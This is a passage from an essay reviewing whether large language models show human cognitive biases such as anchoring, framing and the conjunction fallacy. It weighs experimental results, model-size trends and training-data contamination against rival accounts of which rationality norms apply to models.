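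The misleading function was relevant because it closely resembled a correct solution and, when the researchers supplied any lines, contained part of one. Using it was therefore not a mistake in itself, and Thorstad says that Jones and Steinhardt did not try to show that the models relied on it too much. A fall in accuracy alone is not enough to show this, because misleading evidence also lowers the accuracy of a perfect reasoner.

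The other objection is that the models could presume relevance even where there was none. Thorstad says that they were trained mainly on helpful prompts and had no reason to expect manipulation, just as his readers have no reason to expect him to lie about the studies he cites. More accurately, the developers trained them to predict code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. But his point largely holds, since earlier code in a file is usually a good guide to what comes next.

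These objections are stronger against the fall in accuracy than against the exact copies. The prompt still included the description and the examples, and a function that prints two lists doesn't return their common elements. A programmer who handed in that function would have made a mistake, so on Thorstad's surrogate account the model made one too. When Jones and Steinhardt gave the two functions different names, the rate of exact copies with one line supplied rose from 39 to 48 per cent, so Codex wasn't just repeating what it took to be the same function.

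Another of their experiments avoids the objection about resemblance. Before the problem to be solved, they placed the opening of a randomly chosen problem, followed by a line such as "pass", which makes a Python function do nothing. Accuracy fell from 32.9 per cent to between 2.4 and 10.6 per cent, depending on the line, and Codex reproduced the line in most of its answers. The presumption of relevance is the only possible excuse for this behaviour. Jones and Steinhardt suggest that empty functions may often follow one another on GitHub. Codex may therefore have made a reasonable prediction about the file while failing to do what the programmer wanted.

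### How to show that a model relied too much on an anchor

To show over-use, a researcher needs to know how much weight the anchor deserved. Suppose a model's own estimate of a length is 100 metres, with a typical error of 20, and a guide with a typical error of 40 puts it at 160. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, a Bayesian weights each figure by one over its squared error:

weight of the guide's figure = (1/40²) / (1/20² + 1/40²) = 0.2.

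The best estimate is therefore 100 + 0.2 × 60, or 112 metres. A model that answered 140 would have relied on the guide too much, and one that answered 100 too little.

A similar test would work for code. The researcher could tell the model how often the earlier function is correct, and vary that rate from 10 to 90 per cent. If the model copied the function equally often at every rate, it would be ignoring information about how reliable the function is.

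An even simpler approach is to use an anchor that deserves no weight and make this clear in the prompt. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, did this with 50 factual questions. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. Some prompts attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and others attributed the same number to a reliable reference source. Jhang calculated the anchoring index on a logarithmic scale, so it compares ratios instead of differences.

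With random numbers, the average index for Qwen3-8B, a small model, was about 0.95. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, so Qwen's estimates under the two anchors typically differed by a factor of about 2.15. The index for gpt-oss-120b was about 0.04, a difference of roughly 3 per cent, and the indices for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were also small. Thorstad's defence of Codex does not extend to Qwen, because the prompt gave the source of the number, so there was no reason to presume it was relevant. A person who responded as Qwen did would show the same bias as the subjects with the wheel, but more strongly.

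The low scores are harder to interpret. In preliminary checks, Jhang found that GPT-6.1 Sol and other models could already answer too many of the questions for a proper test. A model that can already give the correct height of Everest will ignore a random number, and may reasonably ignore a reliable source that gives the wrong height.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal (2026)* shows how much anchoring depends on whether the model knows something about the answer. The median anchoring index for gpt-oss-120b was exactly zero on general-knowledge questions, but between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, where the model more or less repeated the anchor. The researchers accept that this may be rational, because the anchor was the only information available. That defence is fair if the number might be a hint, but it would fail if the model knew the number was random. Unlike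 the model, people partly rely on an anchor even when they know something about the answer.

Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that irrelevant numbers shifted the answers of Llama and Qwen models less when the models were more confident, whether or not they were right. A low anchoring index can therefore reflect confidence in a wrong answer. A Bayesian with a firm belief would also shift less in response to real evidence, so the models may be treating irrelevant numbers as weak evidence, although a model should give such numbers no weight even when it is completely uncertain of the answer.

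How the tester introduces the number can also affect its relevance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents (2026)* set out 2,430 ways of running an anchoring test to illustrate how researchers' choices can lead to different conclusions. These versions combined nine models with different questions, instructions, anchor sizes and rules for extreme answers. They also varied whether the number appeared in a comparison question, as in the wheel experiment, or only incidentally. A number in a comparison question looks more like a hint, so an index from one arrangement should not be assumed to apply to all of them.

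### The disease problem

Framing tests change how the options are described but not their outcomes. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and the other read them described as lives lost.

| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | A: 200 people will be saved | B: one-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody |
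| Lives lost | C: 400 people will die | D: one-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that all 600 will die |

A and C have the same outcome, as do B and D. Yet 28 per cent of people chose the gamble when they read about lives saved, and 78 per cent did when they read about lives lost. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so a cautious person may reasonably prefer the certain option and a bolder person the gamble. Invariance rules out only a change of preference between the two wordings.

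Jones and Steinhardt tested GPT-3 on variants of this problem. When the gamble's chance of success was one-third, as in the original problem, GPT-3 chose the gamble far more often when the options were worded as lives lost than as lives saved. At higher chances of success, it consistently chose the gamble under both wordings.

Talboy and Fuller gave the original problem to ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard in March 2023, and to both again, along with GPT-4, that August. The correct answer under each wording was the programme that matched the model's choice under the other. ChatGPT-3.5 switched from A to D in both months, as did GPT-4 in August. Bard also switched in March but chose A and C in August. GPT-4 calculated under both wordings that the two programmes had the same expected result. It then chose A because A was certain, and D because there was a chance that nobody would die, although both reasons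 applied under both wordings.

The study is small, with one answer to each wording in each session. Talboy and Fuller also began by asking the models to imagine being a human without reference materials. A model that followed this instruction well might give the answers people give, even if it would otherwise have recommended something else.

Indifference could also explain a switch between the two wordings. A chooser who cares only about the average number of deaths has no reason to prefer either programme, and breaks no rule by picking A under one wording and D under the other. Testers could rule this out by making the certain option slightly better, so that it saves 210 people and 390 die. A model that still switched to the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths would save ten fewer people on average because of the wording.

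Jhang avoided the problem of indifference by using a framing task with a correct answer. Both versions of the prompt describe a population in which 60 per cent of people belong to one group and 40 per cent to another, and ask for the overall chance of success. One version gives the groups' success rates. If these are 45 and 40 per cent, the answer is 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 40, or 43 per cent. The other version gives the failure rates instead, 55 and 60 per cent. A tester can therefore see whether the two answers differ and which is wrong. But the second version needs an extra subtraction, so a difference could come from an arithmetic error.

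### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that two logically equivalent descriptions can still give a listener different information, because the speaker's choice between them is itself informative. People are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it was full before and "half full" if it was empty before. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore reasonably guess that the glass used to be full.

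The same reasoning can justify some framing effects. Suppose that doctors who favour an operation describe it by its survival rate 80 per cent of the time, while doctors who oppose it do so 40 per cent of the time, and that both otherwise give the death rate. A patient initially thinks the doctor is equally likely to favour or oppose the operation. By Bayes' rule, the patient should put the chance that the doctor favours it at 67 per cent after hearing "80 per cent survive" and at 25 per cent after hearing "20 per cent die". If the doctor knows more than the patient, the wording gives the patient good reason to feel differently about the operation.

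The argument fails if the listener knows that the wording was random, or if the speaker has no relevant knowledge to reveal. When people ask a language model for advice, their wording may show which option they prefer, but that is weak evidence about which option is better. The information must also favour the option chosen. In the disease problem, each wording describes both programmes in the same terms. A speaker who talks about saving lives may be hopeful about treatment in general, but that is not an obvious reason to prefer the certain programme to the gamble.

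Reading the figures as minimums would explain the switch better. In ordinary English, "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, A is better than C. But Talboy and Fuller's prompt described the figures as exact estimates, and GPT-4 used them as exact figures in its calculations, so this reading does not justify GPT-4's switch.

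Telling the model that the wording was chosen at random would test Sher and McKenzie's explanation directly. Jhang used this method for two related effects, the preference for the current option and the preference for a preselected one. Models judged how likely one of two options was to be better for someone. When the prompt stated that chance had decided which option was current or preselected, several of the average effects were small, and none of the preregistered tests confirmed an effect. Advice from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances moved every model's judgment by more than 5 points. The models apparently distinguished a meaningful label from a meaningless one, although failing to confirm an effect does not prove its absence.

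Another possibility is that models rely on the wording because they have little other information. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models (2026)* tested this by letting six models read as many as four of seven cards with further details before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. The gap in choices between the wordings narrowed in most models, but it fell to 10 percentage points or less in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit. Two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. Most of the details counted against the gamble, which could narrow the gap by making the safe option more attractive under both wordings. The study excluded models that reason before answering because Ge and colleagues had found earlier in 2026 that such models were largely insensitive to this kind of framing.

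### A bias that Thorstad accepted

Thorstad's treatment of framing shows that his defence of language models is less one-sided than the defences of human rationality that Kahneman criticised for recognising only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". Thorstad (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, summarised an earlier version of his argument, in which he accepted Talboy and Fuller's results as good evidence of framing effects and argued that these effects were undesirable. In the later version, he lists framing among the biases that still need examination and warns that the strategies he uses elsewhere may not excuse every bias.

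Talboy and Fuller's answers are weak support for that concession, because there are few of them and they were given under an instruction to imagine being human. The gaps of 28 to 66 points in the 2026 study are much better evidence that some models have the bias, and extra information did not remove it.

Whether developers should remove framing effects from a model depends partly on what the model is for. In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior (2025) asks whether models should preserve human framing effects or avoid them for fairness and consistency. A company that uses a model to predict how customers will react to two versions of a warning label needs it to respond to wording as people do. But if a patient asks the same model whether to have an operation, its advice shouldn't change when "80 per cent survive" becomes "20 per cent die".

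## Whether the answers of stronger models show which standard is right

For several of the classic tasks, specialists still defend different norms or different readings of the question. *Individual differences in reasoning* (Stanovich and West, 2000) proposed using data to settle some of these disputes. Both sides had looked mainly at the most common answer. But on almost every task, some untrained people give the answer scored as correct, and who those people are may bear on which norm or reading is right.

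Stanovich and West call the rival camps Meliorists and Panglossians. Meliorists treat the errors as real failures of reasoning and want to improve how people reason. Panglossians, named after the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks that everything is for the best, attribute the errors to slips, misread questions or the experimenter's choice of the wrong norm. Stanovich and West noticed that Panglossians attack a norm only when most people break it, so norms that most people satisfy go unchallenged, although some of those are presumably wrong too.

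Their method rests on Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's 1974 idea that the better people understand a valid principle, the more readily they accept it. Researchers can apply this by explaining the arguments to people and seeing in which direction their answers change, or by comparing the answers of more and less able people.

Slovic and Tversky explained to people the arguments for and against the independence axiom of expected utility theory, using a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In its standard form, the problem consists of two choices. The first is between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of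 $5 million in the second, which violates expected utility theory. If we picture each choice as a lottery with 100 tickets, the two choices differ only in what 89 of the tickets pay, and within each choice those 89 tickets pay the same whichever option one picks. Under the independence axiom, they should therefore not affect the decision. After reading the arguments, people found the case against the axiom at least as convincing as the case for it and mostly kept their answers. By Slovic and Tversky's own principle, that counts against the axiom as a norm for this problem.

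### What the abler students answered

Stanovich and West mostly compared people. They measured ability by students' total scores on the SAT, the American university admissions test, and correlated these with scores on reasoning tasks. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.47 for judging arguments whose validity conflicted with common knowledge, 0.39 for the selection task and 0.35 for statistical reasoning. In a second, larger experiment, a combined score on seven tasks correlated with the SAT at 0.55. People who did well on one task also tended to do well on others, which would not happen if all the errors were random slips.

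The table lists their results for some of the disputed tasks.

| Task | Who had the higher test scores | Supports the usual key? |
|---|---|---|
| Linda problem | The 29 of 150 students who followed the conjunction rule, by 82 points | Yes |
| Selection task with a descriptive rule | The 17 of 214 who chose *p* and not-*q*, by 83 points | Yes |
| Disease problem | Those who chose the same programme under both wordings | Yes |
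| Cab problem | Those who answered above 70 per cent, compared with those nearer 41 | No |
| Medical test for a rare disease | Those who answered above 90 per cent, compared with those below 10 | No |
| Confidence in one's own knowledge | Almost no difference | Unclear |

Oaksford and Chater defend the common answer to the selection task, *p* and *q*, which their model predicts. The 97 students who chose it scored 75 points lower on average than the 17 who chose the logical answer. The gap between students who answered correctly and those who didn't was much smaller when the rule concerned what people must do, a version of the task whose correct answer hardly anyone disputes.

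These are differences in rates, and most of the able students still got the hardest tasks wrong. In the top quarter of the sample, 56 per cent broke the conjunction rule and 82 per cent failed the selection task with a descriptive rule, so a majority vote among them would have gone against the answer key on both tasks. Later research also found a weak relation with intelligence. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* puts the usual correlations at roughly 0.20 to 0.35 for a range of tasks on probability and scientific reasoning. Squared, those correlations mean that intelligence accounts for about 4 to 12 per cent of the variation between people on these tasks.

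### Whether ability is a guide to norms

The journal printed commentaries alongside the article, and several rejected the method. The psychologist Jonathan Baron argued that norms come from analysing a situation, and that even a consensus of experts cannot establish them. Two drops of water added to two more may merge into fewer than four, but that is no reason to revise arithmetic. Peter Ayton compared the method to an election in which votes are weighted by IQ. He also suggested that people with more mathematical training may be more likely to read "probable" in its mathematical sense, which would explain the result for the Linda problem without showing that the other reading is a mistake.

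Adam Goodie and Cristina Williams objected that the method is circular. People score well on aptitude tests partly by giving the accepted answers to reasoning problems, and the method then uses high scorers' answers to decide which answers to accept. Stanovich and West had a partial defence. Nobody disputes the right answer to a vocabulary question, so a link between vocabulary scores and following the conjunction rule would not be true by construction. But the two kinds of test may measure much the same thing. Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, ask whether rationality is distinct from intelligence at all, since both involve solving unfamiliar problems.

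The medical test problem is the clearest case where the method favours the wrong answer. The problem concerns a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, and the correct answer is 2 per cent. Stanovich and West's version stated that the test never misses a case and that the person had been chosen at random, which rules out the assumptions that make the cab problem arguable. Yet the abler students were more likely to answer above 90 per cent. The pattern partly reversed when Stanovich and West removed the phrase "false positive rate", so the students may have misread it. A surprising correlation is therefore a good reason to check the wording and the answer key, but it can't show by itself that the key is wrong.

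### Answers from larger models

The same comparison is easy to make with language models, because developers release them in a range of sizes. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski (2023) gave successive OpenAI models puzzles like the bat-and-ball question and questions that contain a false assumption, such as how many animals Moses took on the ark. The smallest models mostly gave replies that were neither correct nor the usual human mistake. Larger models increasingly gave the intuitive wrong answer. The ChatGPT models mostly answered correctly, even when the researchers kept them from writing out their reasoning.

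If a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents. Before ChatGPT appeared, a researcher applying Stanovich and West's method would have found that more capable models were more likely to answer 10 cents. As these models improved, they first came to resemble human writing more closely, including its mistakes, and only later moved towards the right answer. A trend across models therefore depends on which stage of their development is examined.

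*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader test. Psychologists helped write 220 scenarios covering eight biases, and a program varied the details and the wording. The 45 models tested produced almost 2.9 million responses. Each model's score is the share of its responses that were not marked as biased. Average scores across the eight biases ranged from 42.7 per cent for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 82.2 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini.

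The abstract says that having more than 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", while the conclusion says "by up to 39.5%". Comparing models within one family shows the effect of size more clearly. The table gives the scores for one such family, Qwen2.5.

| Parameters (billions) | All eight biases (%) | Anchoring (%) | Framing (%) | Representativeness (%) |
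|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.7 | 56.3 | 29.6 | 42.8 |
| 1.5 | 45.6 | 55.9 | 13.2 | 47.2 |
| 3 | 59.5 | 56.2 | 34.8 | 50.0 |
| 7 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 35.8 | 47.0 |
| 14 | 66.3 | 70.3 | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| 32 | 69.4 | 72.3 | 60.2 | 40.1 |
| 72 | 69.4 | 76.1 | 55.8 | 40.5 |

The overall score rises with size and then levels off. Training a model to reason before it answers changed the score more than doubling its size did. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same developer, scored 80.0 per cent. The smallest models' low scores are hard to interpret because an irrelevant reply counts as unbiased.

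Representativeness is the exception, since the larger Qwen2.5 models scored slightly worse on it than the 3-billion-parameter one. Stanovich and West would take this as a reason to check the answer key, and one of the printed items suggests they would be right. In that item, the model had to say whether Benjamin, who has tattoos and a baggy designer shirt, or the formally dressed James was more likely to be a photographer. The answer key gave "It could be either". But the question was who is more *likely*, and if photographers dress like Benjamin even slightly more often than other people do, Bayes' rule favours Benjamin. The evidence from strong models is mixed, however, because o4-mini had the highest score on this bias too (71.9 per cent). It may have reasoned better, or it may have learned that a question about clothes and jobs is usually a test for stereotyping.

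Prompting a model is roughly equivalent to explaining the arguments to a person. The more detailed prompts, which asked models to be objective, accurate and fair, raised the average score from 61.0 to 65.5 per cent. But they also made models more inclined to attribute a person's behaviour to character instead of circumstances, and scores on that bias fell from 66.7 to 53.9 per cent. Huang and colleagues also got mixed results with prompts that warned against mental shortcuts. The warnings greatly reduced the habit of picking the first option in a list, but slightly increased the effect of anchors and other irrelevant details. This doesn't show that irrelevant details ought to matter, because Slovic and Tversky's principle is about understanding an argument, and a model that reads a warning has not necessarily understood the argument behind it.

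### Beliefs and preferences

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that the effect of model size depends on the kind of question. They compared older, smaller and larger models from 2023 and 2024, made by four companies. They used Bayes' rule as the norm for questions about beliefs and expected utility theory for questions about preferences.

As models advanced, their answers about beliefs became more rational, while their answers about preferences became more like people's. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions correctly, the small but newer Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer, which the theory counts as irrational, to one of the six preference questions. Claude 3 Haiku did so for three and the larger Claude 3 Opus for four.

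One of the preference problems, from Kahneman and Tversky, has two parts. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between a certain $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both parts, the certain option leaves the person with $1,500, and the gamble leaves them with either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first part and gamble in the second.

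If the answers of stronger models showed which norms are right, these results would support Bayes' rule and count against expected utility theory. That conclusion is not absurd, since Slovic and Tversky's subjects also declined to give up their preferences in the Allais problem. But Bini and colleagues explain the results differently. They conjecture that training advanced models on people's ratings of their answers may pass on human preferences, while more data and computation help the models find the statistical truth about matters of fact.

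A simpler possibility is that the models' training data included descriptions of the experiments. Textbooks give the correct answers to puzzles about belief, but for choices between gambles they report what most people chose. A model that reproduced the textbook answers would look more rational on the puzzles and more human on the gambles, without this pattern reflecting any judgment about norms.

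Recall can't explain everything, because the same split appeared in two newer tasks. In one, models saw a series of numbers in which each value partly carried over from the last, and forecast the next two. Suppose the series has an average of zero, half of each value carries over, and the latest value is 10. The best forecasts are 5 and then 2.5, while someone who thinks 80 per cent carries over will forecast 8 and 6.4. People tend to overestimate the carry-over in this way, and so did the smaller models. The larger ones came close to the true rate. In the other task, models saw charts of share prices and decided how much to invest. Visually striking price movements influenced the larger models more than the smaller ones, which made the larger models more like people.

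Bini and colleagues also told the models to think of themselves as rational investors who follow expected utility theory, which made both kinds of answer somewhat more rational. The models could therefore follow the theory a little better than they did by default, but following it when instructed to is not the same as finding it convincing.

### Remembering the answer key

The main obstacle to learning about norms from stronger models is contamination, the presence of a test item or its published solution in a model's training text. The Linda problem, the selection task and the cab problem appear in many books and web pages, usually with the standard solution. A larger model trained on more text is likely to have memorised more of them. When it gives the answer in the key, it may only be repeating the judgement of the people who wrote the key. Using its answer to support the standard would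 then be a form of Stich's appeal to experts.

On the cab problem, more able students tended to answer about 80 per cent, which gave some support to critics of the usual answer of 41 per cent. A language model that answers 41 per cent doesn't cancel that evidence, because it could have learned the answer from books that print it.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, tested for recall by making famous puzzles trivial. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the solver must decide whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting changes the difference between any two colours by 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to match, the other two colours must both reach zero, so their numbers must start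 equal or differ by a multiple of three, and no two of these do. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off until all are maroon.

Every model did worse on the 97 trivial versions than on the originals. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4 to 17.5 per cent correct and GPT-4o from 75.3 to 19.6. OpenAI's o3 did best on the trivial versions, but fell from 87.6 to 74.2. Human markers found that o1 wrongly gave almost exactly the original puzzle's solution in 22 of the 97 cases.

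To test whether the familiar wording caused the errors, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the trivial versions with the same logic but a new setting, such as football fans instead of chameleons. The table gives the percentage of those 64 puzzles that each of several models answered correctly.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
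| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All the models did better with the new setting, so the resemblance to a famous puzzle was part of the problem. But most still solved the famous, harder puzzle more often than an easy one in an unfamiliar setting. This is hard to explain unless recall had raised their scores on the famous puzzles.

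A user who sends a well-known puzzle with one number changed may have made a typing error, in which case answering the original could be helpful. But a helpful assistant would also mention the discrepancy, and some of the replies ignored it.

A similar change to the Linda problem would separate recall from reasoning. The options could be "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller *or* is active in the feminist movement." The second is at least as probable as the first, because it is true whenever the first is. A model that remembers only that "bank teller" is the right answer will now choose the wrong option. The effects of changing names in the Linda problem already suggest that some models rely on such cues.

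### New problems and newer models

A model can't recall the answer to a new problem, but it can still fail for reasons unrelated to the norm. Malek and colleagues generated logical formulas at random and asked which of four assignments of true and false made each formula true. With formulas up to four levels deep, o1 was right every time. With formulas up to 12 levels deep, which used the same 16 basic statements and the same rules of logic, it was right 35 per cent of the time, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will get 100 steps in a row right only about 37 per cent of the time. Stanovich and West would call such a failure a computational limitation, and it gives no reason to doubt the norm or the model's grasp of it.

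The models of 2026 do better on new items, but not uniformly. In the study by Avena and colleagues, disguising famous probability puzzles still lowered scores, and Jev, which always solved the original Linda problem, often failed new ones like it. But models that could reason first did very well on Filbry and colleagues' invented proteins, a task with no published solution to remember. General models now produce mathematical proofs that a computer has checked line by line, so a lack of logical ability cannot explain why one of them fails a puzzle about four cards.

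Even correct answers to new problems are weak evidence about a disputed norm. Developers reward models for reaching the accepted answers to problems in mathematics and logic, and a model can learn from this to apply the accepted norm to cases it has never seen. Goodie and Williams's worry about circularity is therefore more serious for models than for students, who were not selected and trained on thousands of answer keys before taking the test.

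Disagreement is more informative, because a strong model that departs from the key does so despite this training. In Abe and colleagues' selection task, for example, both gpt-oss models turned an extra card, and the literal wording of the rule supported them. Someone who assumed that the models were wrong would have missed the flaw in the question. But the models' answer was only a reason to look for a flaw, and someone had to read the rule to confirm it.

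## Whether the standard fits what a language model is doing

Even when a question is clear and its answer key is correct, it may be unclear whether a language model should give the answer in the key. That depends on what the model is. A tester might judge it as a stand-in for a person, a program that predicts text, something with beliefs, or a tool doing a job with limited computation. The same bias score means something different in each case.

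### A stand-in for a person

*Cognitive bias in large language models* introduces the surrogate account to address two doubts about applying human norms directly to models. This account judges a model's response as if a person had given it.

Norms may not apply to language models at all. Models may lack consciousness, unified agency, voluntary control or a real understanding of norms, and some philosophers think this makes them unfit to be governed by norms. The surrogate account avoids this problem because it concerns an imagined person, to whom norms certainly apply. Similarly, we can call a translation program's sentence ungrammatical if it would be ungrammatical coming from a speaker, without deciding whether the program has a duty to speak correctly.

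The other doubt is whether the norms that apply to models differ radically from ours. If so, the imagined person is irrelevant. Thorstad accepts this but sets the doubt aside, because anyone who takes it seriously has no strong reason to look for human biases in models. That is a fair reply to researchers who use the human standard, but it limits what Thorstad's defences can establish. If different norms apply to models, showing that a person could reasonably turn over the *q* card in the selection task does not show that Chinchilla was right to do so, and the human standard cannot support the charge of bias either.

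The account also doesn't specify what the imagined person can see and do. Thorstad's example is the list of famous women and less famous men. He says a model has the same availability bias as people if it gives the same wrong answer under similar conditions. But a model has the whole list in its prompt when it answers, and a person who could see the whole list could just count the names. If that person still got the answer wrong, it probably wouldn't be because famous names are easier to remember. So whether the model has the human bias depends on which human conditions the tester treats as similar.

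Thorstad borrows the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson's distinction between biased inputs, the states and processes that work on them, the resulting judgements, and the actions that follow. He is concerned with the processes and the judgements, but he allows readers who think that models only simulate reasoning to apply his arguments to the judgements alone. A bias score fits this narrower reading best, because it counts answers that would be faulty if a person gave them and doesn't measure how the model arrived at them.

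### A text predictor

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should not evaluate models as if they were humans. They recommend a "teleological approach", which explains a system by the problem it developed to solve. Their example from biology is Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds and finds them months later. It does better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, a related species that relies much less on stored seeds. A base language model is trained to predict the next word of internet text, so its strengths and weaknesses should reflect that task.

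This led McCoy and colleagues to predict that models would do better on tasks that are common in their training text, and on questions whose correct answer is a likely piece of text, even when the task has a fixed procedure and likelihood ought to make no difference. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks, including decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a set number of places along the alphabet. People on puzzle forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, so it is about 60 times as common online as a shift of 2. Both models were much better at decoding a shift of 13, although the method is the same. With that shift, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of ordinary sentences but only 13 per cent of sentences whose words were in a jumbled order.

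Many of GPT-4's wrong answers were fluent. For one message encoded with a shift of 12, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 gave "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

Bayes' rule shows why such errors are likely. The best output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input given output) × P(output).

For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every sentence but one, so it doesn't matter how common that sentence is. A model that decodes the cipher imperfectly will give several sentences a first factor above zero. Suppose the coded message fits an odd sentence ten times as well as an ordinary one, but the ordinary sentence is a thousand times as common. The model will then assign the ordinary sentence 100 times the probability of the odd one.

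A model's tendency to favour common numbers could produce answers that look like a human bias. GPT-4 could count a list of 30 letters, but it also answered 30 when there were 29, and 30 is much more common in ordinary text. In the cab problem, a model that answers 80 per cent instead of 41 may have ignored the base rate, or it may have favoured a rounder number. Changing the figures would separate these explanations. If 17 per cent of the cabs are blue and the witness is right 83 per cent of the time, the correct answer is exactly 50 per cent, while someone who ignores the base rate will answer 83. A model that only favours common numbers should do better on this version.

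McCoy and colleagues also object to relying on tests written for people. A problem often has only one right answer but many wrong ones, so a test designed around human mistakes may miss other mistakes that a model makes. They would first describe a model's errors without reference to human ones, then check which of the model's errors people share. They suspect that people show most of the same effects more weakly, but they did not test people.

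Training a model to reason reduces these effects but does not necessarily remove them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's o1. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely. It could form acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9 against 100 per cent). But it used far more tokens on the less common second-letter task, a difference that a tester counting only correct answers would have missed.

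### When a good prediction breaks the conjunction rule

Suppose a web page prints the Linda problem and then a student's answer, and that students on the web choose the conjunction 85 per cent of the time, as students did in the 1983 study. During training, a model's penalty for each word is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the word that came next. The table treats each answer as a single word and compares two models.

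| Model | Probability given to the conjunction (%) | Average penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts what students write | 85 | 0.61 |
| Follows the conjunction rule | 1 | 5.65 |

If 85 per cent of the students on the training pages choose the conjunction, a model gets the lowest average penalty by giving that answer a probability of 85 per cent. A model trained perfectly on such pages would choose the conjunction every time at temperature zero. Its 85 per cent is a correct estimate of how likely the student is to write that answer, not a judgement about what Linda does for a living.

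If the page comes from a textbook, the next words will probably be the correct solution, and a good predictor will give that instead. If some pages continue with students' answers and all the others with the solution, the conjunction is the more likely continuation only when more than 59 per cent of the pages continue with students' answers (0.5/0.85). Most published discussions of Linda explain the puzzle, so a good predictor could easily get the famous version right and an unfamiliar version wrong. Jev's results followed this pattern, though other causes could have produced it.

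A language model follows something like the conjunction rule when it assigns probabilities to text. Every text that begins "Linda is a bank teller and is active" also begins "Linda is a bank teller". The model multiplies the probabilities of successive tokens, so the longer opening can never be more probable than the shorter one. These probabilities can therefore be coherent even when the model's answer about Linda breaks the rule.

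Whether this explanation also excuses the error depends on what the model is for. A base model works as intended when it continues a page of students' answers with the conjunction. But someone who asks an assistant which statement is more probable wants a judgment about the statements themselves, so choosing the conjunction is still an error. McCoy and colleagues compare the errors of language models to human back pain, which biologists trace partly to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. Back pain is still a problem when its cause is known, and they likewise treat the models' errors as shortcomings that users should be careful about.

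Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi may therefore be right to suggest that models look irrational because researchers judge them by measures that differ from their training goals. But this explanation rebuts the charge of bias only when the person using the model shares those goals. It is also incomplete for assistants, because McCoy and colleagues analysed next-word prediction and left the later training on people's ratings for future work.

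### A holder of beliefs

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish irrational from arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational because the norms of rationality don't apply to it. They argue that base models are arational, but that models trained to be truthful are subject to the same coherence norms as people.

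Hofweber and colleagues start from what makes something a belief. A belief is defective just because it is false, but other kinds of representation are not. Someone who wrongly believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. Unlike Dennett, who based his account on how we interpret a system's behaviour, Hofweber and colleagues ask what its internal states are supposed to achieve. In a base model, they are supposed to help predict text. A false representation of the world that improved the predictions would not be defective, so it would not be a belief.

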